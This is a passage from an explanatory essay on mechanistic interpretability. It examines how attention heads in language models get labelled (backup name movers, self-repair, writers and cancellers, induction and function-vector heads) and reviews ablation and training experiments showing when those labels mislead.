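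A transfer test can still be useful for such heads if it transfers the information they carry. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads appear to pass later heads the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with an altered position signal. This reduced the gap between the two names' logits by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they used sentences with different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% as large.

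These heads therefore pass a transfer test for position but would fail one for the identity of the name, even though both tests use the same heads and task. Before choosing the prompts, a researcher has to decide what information a head must carry to fit its label.

### When other components hide the damage

Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant. The three name movers in GPT-2 small are the standard example, because other heads make up for most of their loss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment by setting the heads to zero. Removing the three name movers changed the original gap of 2.57 between the names by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backup name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

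Wang and colleagues suspected that this was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so could teach a model to work when heads are missing. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer's output often changed in a way that compensated.

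Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's own direct contribution to it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found partial self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted better without the head.

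Some of this compensation comes from layer normalisation, not from another component taking over the removed head's job. Before the output, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream usually makes the stream smaller. The divisor is then smaller too, so all the other contributions end up larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this explains up to 30% of self-repair.

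In another mechanism, a later component stops counteracting a head once the head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Copy suppression produces this effect, and Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that do so too.

Several mechanisms can operate at once. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers took Pythia-410M and removed, one at a time, ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. As they did so, the backup heads contributed more, while copy suppression fell almost to zero. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads, those backup heads barely responded, so whatever makes them compensate must reach them at least partly by another route.

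In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the word "backup" is misleading because it suggests a component that switches on after a failure. An ordinary ablation compares only two states of the model, so it can't distinguish such a component from one that responds in proportion to its input.

They therefore changed the main component gradually. For each true statement they had a matching false one, and they moved the component's activation from its value on one towards its value on the other. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the value from the other statement. They then measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the model's verdict of true or false, and fitted a straight line:

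$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the later component's contribution followed a nearly straight line as the main component's signal grew. If the later component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would have stayed flat and then risen. Of 81 later directions (mostly single neurons, or directions in a component's weights), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning they opposed the verdict more, or supported it less, as the main component's signal grew. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights. The lines also predicted measurements at doses that the researchers had left out of the fit, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 across the models.

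In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the same pattern, all as counterweights, but the other three did not. In the larger models, the straight line held only within the normal range of activations. The results are good evidence against a switch for many components, but they don't establish that all self-repair works this way. Separately, Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers move names on more general text without any ablation, which is evidence against reading "backup" literally. The label describes how these heads relate to the three name movers on IOI sentences.

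Heads like these are hard to find by testing one head at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head on any such measure in the intact model. Their method measures the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and ranks heads by the increase:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated} \mid \text{name movers removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated} \mid \text{name movers present})$$

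Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the model's predictions change. With this score, a randomly chosen backup name mover ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best measure on the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The method therefore finds heads that compensate specifically for the name movers, although either a dormant backup or a counterweight could produce an increase in effect.

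A small ablation effect is thus weak evidence against a role name unless someone has also removed the likely substitutes. But self-repair is usually incomplete, and a few heads tend to matter far more than the rest, so Rushing and Nanda expect ablation to identify most of the important ones. They also had the impression, which they did not test systematically, that previous-token and induction heads do not undergo self-repair.

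### Writers and cancellers

A group of heads can also have almost no effect on a task because its members have opposing effects. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found this among candidate function-vector heads in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters.

The models had to infer a rule from four examples, each with two numbers from 0 to 7 and a label, A or B. Under the rule "A if the sum is above 7", "3,5" has the label A and "1,2" has the label B. This rule belongs to the family Han-yu Wang calls hierarchical. In the modular family, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The model's score, called the readout, was the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other.

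Han-yu Wang first looked for heads whose direct contribution to this readout depended on the labels in the examples, and added the heads with the largest contributions overall. The next step used pairs of prompts with the same final question but examples that followed different rules. Let $R^{\text{clean}}$ be the readout with the original rule and $R^{\text{corr}}$ the readout with the changed one. An intervention on one head's direct path to the output gives a third value, $R^{\text{direct}}_h$. The head's score is the average over pairs of

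$$\frac{R^{\text{direct}}_h - R^{\text{corr}}}{R^{\text{clean}} - R^{\text{corr}}}$$

A positive score means the head moves the model towards the answer under the original rule. Heads that passed a significance test counted as "writers" if they scored at least 0.05 and "cancellers" if they scored −0.05 or lower. Han-yu Wang then kept these labels fixed and set each group to zero on 500 new prompts. The table gives the change in the readout, in nats, and the model's accuracy before and after removing the cancellers.

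| Task and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy, before and after removing cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6%, 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6%, 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8%, 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6%, 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6%, 58.2% |
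| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2%, 59.8% |

In the first row, the eight writers and six cancellers have substantial effects separately, but these happen to balance, so someone who ablated all 14 heads together would conclude that they hardly matter. The balance depends on the ablation method. When Han-yu Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, removing both groups lowered the readout by 0.17.

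Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But these models were not good at the task to begin with, since guessing between two labels would be right about half the time. The modular results need particular caution because, if the number pairs are drawn evenly, about 71% of the sums are not divisible by the chosen number, so a model could gain accuracy just by favouring one label.

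Accuracy and the readout can also move in opposite directions. Replacing the writers with their averages on the modular task lowered the readout in all three models but raised accuracy, from 54.6% to 63.4% in the 1-billion-parameter model. A researcher who assigned roles by accuracy might have called these writers harmful. The two measures can differ because the readout averages the size of the changes, while accuracy counts only the prompts on which the preferred answer changes.

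The paper's title is also broader than its evidence. Researchers usually select function-vector heads by testing whether a head's average output restores the right answer in prompts with scrambled labels. Han-yu Wang used a different procedure and did not measure how much the two sets of heads overlap. The cancellers are candidates for function-vector heads, and the standard procedure might exclude many of them.

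### Heads that change sides

The groups kept their opposing effects when Han-yu Wang moved them from one family of rules to the other. The tasks in both families share a format and a pair of labels, so the next test used two quite different tasks in Pythia-410M: giving the opposite of a word and naming the capital of a country.

The cancellers from the hierarchical task still worked against the correct answer on capitals. On opposites, removing the same group lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56, so the group supported the answer on that task. Head 11.4 was the strongest canceller on both rule tasks by average direct contribution, but removing it lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.069 on opposites and had almost no effect on capitals.

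The comparison is weakened because the measure changed along with the task. Han-yu Wang measured the difference between two labels on the rule tasks, but the logit of one correct answer on the word tasks. A head that raised every logit equally would look supportive on the second measure without affecting the model's probabilities. The 1.56 is large enough to deserve attention, but comparing the correct word with plausible wrong ones would be more convincing.

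"Canceller" therefore describes head 11.4's effect on a particular task, as measured by a particular readout, rather than a permanent property of the head. A full label would be something like "canceller on the hierarchical rule task in Pythia-410M, by the difference in label log-probabilities". If a paper shortens this to "canceller head", a reader may remove the head to improve the model, and so damage its performance on opposites.

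A head that helps on some tasks and hurts on others may still have one general mechanism. For example, copy suppression explains why head 10.7 in GPT-2 small opposes the correct name on IOI and helps elsewhere. For 11.4, Han-yu Wang found that almost all of the negative contribution on the rule tasks came from the labels in the examples. Shuffling what the head read from different positions, while keeping its attention weights fixed, removed 82% of this contribution on the hierarchical task and 52% on the modular task. The suppression evidently depends on what the head reads, but this doesn't explain why the head supports the right answer on opposites.

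### Changing the position and part of speech

A name can also be too broad within a single task. The S-inhibition heads are named after the subject, "John", which is the only repeated name in the original IOI sentences. Wang and colleagues also repeated "Mary" by adding a sentence about her before the one in which John gives something away. The S-inhibition heads then attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and GPT-2 small wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added sentence alone did not cause the errors. The heads may respond to repeated names in general, not just to the subject.

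In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) planned a series of such changes for heads that seem to help a model resolve ambiguous words. "Lamb", for example, is meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from a word like "lamb" to the word before it, and whose attention developed during training at the same time as the model's ability to separate the meanings. In Pythia-14M, a very small model, the two best candidates were heads 1 and 2 in layer 3, with layers and heads numbered from one.

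In the original sentences, the useful word always comes just before the ambiguous one, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would also attend to the useful word. Rivière and Trott first checked whether the candidate heads attended more to these useful words than to previous words in general. Head 3.2 did, which seemed to support calling it more than a previous-token head. But when they inserted "sort of" to make "friendly sort of lamb", head 3.2 attended mainly to "of", while head 3.1 still attended to "friendly".

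They then changed the part of speech. In "He swung the bat", a verb gives the clue to the meaning of "bat", and in "The pond was drained", a noun gives the clue to the meaning of "drained". Neither candidate generalised well to these sentences. Pythia-14M had almost entirely separate sets of heads for verb clues and noun clues, mostly in its last layer. "Head that attends to a noun's modifier" is therefore a safer name for 3.1 than "disambiguation head".

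Some heads in Pythia-410M passed more of the tests. Head 1.14, for instance, attended to the clue across changes in position and part of speech. Attention does not establish a causal role, so Rivière and Trott also removed the query and key weights of selected heads. Without these weights, where a head attends no longer depends on the words, but the head still writes an output.

The test used people's ratings of how related a word's meanings were in two sentences, and measured how much of the variation in these ratings the model's representations could explain. In Pythia-14M, this share was only 15% at the end of training. Disabling the two candidate heads lowered it by about 3 percentage points more than disabling other heads in the same layer, averaged over training. In Pythia-410M, the share was 52%, but disabling the six most robust heads lowered it by only about 0.1 points more than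 disabling the control heads, averaged across layers. In the best-performing layer, there was no clear difference.

The heads with the broader behaviour thus had the smaller measured effect. Other heads in the larger model may perform the same function, or later layers may recover the information. Rivière and Trott had no human ratings for the altered sentences, so they ran the ablations only on the originals, where the clue comes directly before the noun. They therefore could not tell whether the more robust heads matter most when the clue is elsewhere.

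They also didn't test whether these heads respond to ambiguity at all. A head that attends from "lamb" to "marinated" might also attend from "pork" to "marinated", even though "pork" isn't ambiguous. Across nine versions of Pythia-14M trained from different random starting weights, the head that attended most to the clue was in layer 3 in about half and layer 4 in the others. A label for head 3.2 in one version therefore can't be transferred to head 3.2 in another without repeating the tests.

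## Drawing conclusions from a class of named heads

When someone has tested an induction head in one model, the shared name is little evidence that untested induction heads behave the same way. It is also little evidence that the whole class explains an ability of the model, such as learning from examples in a prompt, though both conclusions may be right.

### How much induction heads differ

The usual description of an induction head covers the case where the current token has appeared once before. But in ordinary text, a common token has often appeared many times, followed by different tokens. After "the king ... the horse ... the", an induction head could attend to "king", to "horse" or to both.

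Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They showed the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition and head 6 to the first, while head 4 spread its attention roughly evenly over all of them. Head 7 did the same but also attended to the tokens around each successor.

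When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. They also made three scrambled versions of the phrase and showed each version three times in a mixed order. All three versions contained the same tokens, so a head that matched only the current token would have attended to that token's successors in every version. Most of the heads preferred successors from the matching version. Head 7 attended to all the versions during the first three phrases and only later settled on the matching one.

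Saanum and Schulz suggest that head 7 learns within the prompt, perhaps from a signal about its prediction errors. A simpler explanation may be that the head matches a prefix of two or three tokens. Such a head could distinguish the versions, and early in the sequence it would have few matching phrases to attend to. The experiment used one phrase and measured only attention, so it doesn't show how these differences affect the model's predictions.

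*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "adaptive" and "static" induction heads. In one of its 32 natural-language tests, the model has to name a person "whose last name is only three letters long", and the candidates after "David" are "Lee" and "Chen". In such cases, the adaptive heads attended to the correct token, while the static heads did not favour either candidate. Matching a longer prefix word for word is unlikely to be enough here, because the clue is the length of the name.

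Induction heads also differ in what they copy. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish token-level heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept-level heads, which copy whole words that span several tokens. Concept-level heads handle tasks like translating single words, while token-level heads are vital for copying nonsense text. When the researchers ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

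Ranking heads by prefix-matching score can hide this difference. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helps translate between English, French and German. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, higher than the 0.75 of a head that copies text literally, but its copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the literal head. Someone who looked only at prefix-matching scores would rank the translation head higher and might wrongly expect it to be the better copier.

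### What heads in two models can have in common

Similar problems arise when researchers compare heads across models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways components of different models might correspond.

| Correspondence | What the components share | Example for two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | They meet the same functional definition | Both attend to the previous token |
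| Position | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Both are halfway through their models |
| Development | They emerge at a similar point in training | Both appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | They interact with other components in similar ways | Both read what a previous-token head writes |
| Configuration | They correspond to similar regions or structures in the weights | Both have weights in the same region |

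Trott treats shared function as the minimum for saying two components do the same thing. The other correspondences make the claim more specific and can strengthen it. Trott considers induction heads good candidates for generalisation because they seem to correspond in function, development, relation and relative position. Trott says they share a relational structure by definition, but this is true only if the definition is mechanistic.

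To test two of the correspondences, Trott studied previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. There were nine versions of each size, trained from different random seeds, which set a model's starting weights. For each head at 16 points in training, Trott measured the average attention to the previous token in a sentence of $n$ tokens:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

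The sentences came from ten English stories. In all 36 models, strong attention to the previous token emerged at around 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens). A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. In larger models, the behaviour emerged slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peak scores.

Position was much less regular. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across the four sizes, scores showed only a weak tendency to peak in the middle layers. So a researcher has a good idea of when a previous-token head will form in a new Pythia model, but has to search for where it is.

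The regular timing is less impressive than the 95% figure makes it seem, because curves that start low, rise once and flatten will resemble each other closely. The curve also plots the highest score in each model, whichever head has it, so it doesn't describe the growth of a particular head. Trott measured only attention, so the results don't show that the heads play the same part in each model's predictions.

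Other experiments suggest why position varies. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) took an untrained model with 1 billion parameters and inserted the output of a layer from the same model after 5,000 training steps, when that layer contained previous-token heads. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest after this change were also among the top five at the end of training. The effect is small, but it suggests that random starting weights already make some heads more likely to become induction heads.

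How a model is built can also affect where its induction heads appear. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with one that started with four layers and grew by duplicating layers during training. They traced the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads back through these duplications and found only four ancestors, two of which accounted for ten of the twelve. As a result, strong heads recurred at the same position within layers, at intervals of four layers. The ordinary model, which had the same final depth and training data, showed no similar pattern.

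### The claim about in-context learning

The best-known conclusion about a class of heads is that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in a prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis about large models and called their evidence preliminary and indirect, but later writers have often left out these qualifications.

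The argument is easy to overstate because it combines findings from different models, as the common explanation of the mechanism does. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. In large models, the evidence was mainly that high-scoring heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. Olsson and colleagues had not traced the circuit in those models or removed the heads from them.

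They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. If $L_t$ is the average loss at token $t$, the measure is

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

(Olsson and colleagues subtract in the other order, but a positive number is easier to read.) Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. It rose to roughly 0.4 nats over a short period, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

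Two things that develop together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They gave every head $h$ a key that mixes the current and previous tokens:

$$k^h_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha^h$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, a head can do induction without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. This is good evidence that induction is sufficient for a large improvement, but a big model may have other ways to achieve it.

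The strongest evidence came from ablation, which Olsson and colleagues ran only on their smaller models. Testing every head takes a lot of compute in large models, because there are more heads to remove and each run requires more computation. They rated the strength of their overall case as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
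|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The popular version of the claim belongs in the bottom right cell, where the evidence is weakest. Olsson and colleagues also note that the case is stronger for the period when the heads form than for the end of training, since the mechanism could change while the token-loss difference stays the same. In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write more cautiously that the formation of induction heads "coincides" with the improvement.

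### Removing induction heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran ablations on two larger open models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. They also measured in-context learning differently, using few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt.

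They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. This meant about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers. In some tasks, the model had to label strings of letters "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" if they didn't. In others, it had to label pairs of words by category, with one label for a fruit followed by an animal and another for a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the tasks.

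| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs with two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM, repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
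| InternLM, word pairs with two labels, 10 examples | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Guessing between two labels would be right about 50% of the time. So Llama could barely recognise repeated letters after losing 3% of its heads, though it could still do much of the task after losing the same number of random heads.

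On more ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of the examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, ablating the top 1% of heads reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews, the benefit fell by 113%, so the examples now made the model's answers worse. But on a hate-speech task, ablating the top 1% of Llama's heads did not reduce the benefit considerably more than ablating random ones.

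They also tested whether the heads matter because of induction. They stopped each head from attending to tokens that had followed a token of the same kind as the current one, but left the rest of the head intact. In Llama, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on repeated letters to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% after removing the heads. In InternLM, blocking the pattern usually did more harm than removing the heads.

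This supports an induction-like role, but the block was broad. On the letter tasks, it prevented a head at the final colon from attending to the labels in the examples. That could also impair a head that uses those labels to identify the task without copying any of them. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that they identified the heads only by behaviour, and that their experiments can't show whether other mechanisms also contribute.

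### Comparing induction heads with function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested one such alternative, function-vector (FV) heads. To find heads whose outputs represent the task in a prompt's examples, researchers first record a head's average output on prompts with correct examples, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". They then shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer show the task, and put the head's average output back. The head's FV score is the resulting change in the model's output for the correct answer $y$:

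$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $\bar a$ is the average output of head $a$. If restoring one head's average output makes "Cairo" more likely, that head probably carries information about the task of naming capitals.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two classes in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They treated the top 2% of heads by each score as members of the class. In seven models, no head belonged to both classes, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. The low overlap is weaker evidence of separation in the smallest models, where each class contains very few heads (about one in Pythia-70M, which has only 48 heads in total).

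In most models, however, FV heads had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, and induction heads had similarly high FV scores. Someone who removes the top induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that carry task information, especially if they remove many.

Yin and Steinhardt replaced between 1% and 20% of heads with their average outputs and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. They used different tasks to calculate FV scores. Removing FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap was wider in larger models. At this stage, removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova's findings.

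The result changed when Yin and Steinhardt accounted for overlap. They removed heads with high induction scores but left the top 2% of FV heads in place. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads. When they instead removed FV heads and kept the top induction heads, accuracy still fell substantially. But in Pythia-70M the two classes had similar effects, so results from small models, which are the easiest to study, can be misleading about larger ones.

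This is strong evidence against crediting few-shot learning in these models mainly to induction heads. But the comparison favours FV heads, which are selected for helping the model answer few-shot prompts correctly, while induction heads are selected for where they attend in random text. It isn't surprising, then, that FV heads matter more for few-shot accuracy. Using separate tasks for selection and testing prevents the heads from being chosen for a particular task, but it doesn't remove this advantage. The FV class may also be mixed, since Han-yu Wang found that some candidates work against the correct answer.

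Differences between the tasks may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In Crosbie and Shutova's tests, the correct label nearly always appears in the examples, so a model can do well by finding a similar example and copying its label. Yin and Steinhardt took many of their tasks from a collection in which the model often has to produce a word that isn't in the prompt. Induction heads should be more useful when the answer can be copied. But Crosbie and Shutova didn't calculate FV scores, so it is unclear how many of the heads they removed also carried task information.

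### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues had measured the token-loss difference rather than few-shot accuracy, and they pointed out that researchers used "in-context learning" for both. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations with the token-loss difference. By that measure, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing FV heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. They think their conclusions differ from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure.

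Kapl and colleagues found the same reversal in 3-billion-parameter models, and their results help to explain it. They removed 9% of the heads and measured the increase in loss at each position in a long text. Beyond the first few tokens, the effect of removing FV heads soon became roughly constant, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing throughout the text.

Measuring in-context learning as the difference in loss between two token positions misses damage that is equal at both. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. If removing some heads adds 0.2 to both losses, the model predicts worse at both positions, but the difference is still 0.4. A head can therefore matter a great deal for prediction and have no effect on this measure.

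Kapl and colleagues also show that the importance of a class depends on the model's design. Besides the ordinary and grown models, they tested a looped model, which runs the same block of layers twice for each prediction. FV heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three. But when they removed larger numbers of induction heads while keeping the top FV heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary one. The claim that induction heads contribute little to few-shot learning may therefore be close to true of one model and misleading about another trained on the same data.

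### Whether induction heads account for copying

A few heads with high induction scores may produce only part of a model's ability to continue repeated text, even though this behaviour defines induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports tests on several models in which the researchers removed the five heads with the highest induction scores and measured how much better each model predicted a block of random tokens the second time it appeared. Removing the heads reduced this gain by between 3.6% and 63.7%, so every model could still use the repetition.

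Components other than induction heads also contribute to copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head from Pythia-70M, which lowered the model's score for completing copied sequences by 1.41. Removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Across eight small models, those with a higher top induction score tended to benefit more from context, but with so few models the relationship was not statistically significant.

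The number of induction heads is also a poor measure of how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with an extra component built to copy from the context. On sequences of 128 tokens, the rest of each model had only 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15, yet the models with the extra component copied better. These models are unusual, but they show that a model with few induction heads can still copy well if another component can do the copying.

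### Heads that change role during training

Even if induction heads contribute little to few-shot learning in a finished model, they may have helped that ability develop during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when the induction heads appeared, then continued to rise.

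Many of the final FV heads had high induction scores early in training, but these scores later fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction, partly because FV behaviour develops so late that a head has little opportunity to acquire it first and become an induction head afterwards.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some induction heads seem to become FV heads. Induction may be an early version of the FV mechanism, which replaces it because it is better at few-shot tasks. Alternatively, these heads may be polysemantic, carrying out both induction and something else, and their induction scores may fall as they take on more functions. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation because removing FV heads with low induction scores still harms performance a lot. However, some FV heads never had high induction scores, so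 induction can't be a necessary stage for every FV head.

They suggested testing the first explanation by interfering with induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues did something close to this with a training method called HAPAX. When a pair of neighbouring tokens repeated one from earlier in the text, they left its second token out of the training loss. The model still read these tokens, which made up 31.7% of the total, but training no longer pushed it to predict them by copying.

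HAPAX training greatly reduced copying. In a model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than after standard training. Twelve of the standard model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, but only one HAPAX head did. Six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the token that induction would predict. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying after 5,000 steps, so having fewer tokens to learn from does not by itself explain the loss of copying.

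The HAPAX model could still learn from examples. Şahin and colleagues gave both models 34 tasks whose answers can't normally be copied from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. Average accuracy was 19.5% with HAPAX and 20.6% with standard training. Sometimes another example in the prompt had the same answer. When the researchers excluded these cases, HAPAX did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. FV heads still formed and mattered for these tasks.

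Both models acquired few-shot learning at similar times, though the HAPAX model never had the sudden rise in prefix matching. This weakens the argument that few-shot learning must depend on induction heads because the two appear together. The token-loss difference improved abruptly in the standard model and appeared to worsen in the HAPAX model. When Şahin and colleagues restricted the measure to tokens that copying couldn't predict, the abrupt improvement disappeared and there was no clear difference between the models, because the original measure had mostly reflected copying.

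The experiment doesn't rule out that induction helps FV heads form, because some prefix matching remained and might be enough. Accuracy was also low in both models, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, but larger models or harder tasks might depend more on induction. The results are harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that a model needs a burst of strong induction heads before it can learn tasks from examples.

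A label can also become inaccurate as a head's role changes during training. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracked heads through training on tasks involving names and locations. Heads often went from inactive to specialised and back, with more changes in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. A label assigned at one checkpoint therefore needs retesting at a later one.

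## Choosing the unit to name: whole heads, parts of heads or learned features

Some labels are bad because a head is the wrong thing to name. The line width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 has three unrelated jobs, so any short name leaves something out, however carefully someone tests it. Several heads can also share one job, and naming each head separately may then miss the job altogether.

### Why a head can do what a neuron cannot

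Luger and colleagues point out that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition. A head can write in many independent directions, whereas a neuron can only scale one fixed output vector.

A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. If a neuron responds both to French text and to phone numbers, it writes along the same direction either way, so a later layer can't distinguish the two from this neuron alone. The layer also needs input from other neurons, such as one that responds to French text and to recipes. If both neurons are active, the text is probably French. The model then represents "French" with a combination of neurons that also take part in other combinations, which is called superposition.

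A head writes $W_O W_V x_j$ for each token it attends to, which can point in as many independent directions as the head has dimensions (64 in GPT-2 small). A head could write along $u_1$ when it joins a split year and along $u_2$ when it links the parts of a word. If the two directions are perpendicular, a later component can detect the first behaviour from this head's output $h$ alone by computing $u_1 \cdot h$, which is zero whenever the head writes along $u_2$.

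A polysemantic head may still share its behaviours with other heads, and Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line width head does. They would like someone to find weights for three new heads that each do one of the three jobs, and check that together they reproduce the original head's output. If that worked, each new head could be named separately, with a short and accurate label.

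### When several heads share a behaviour

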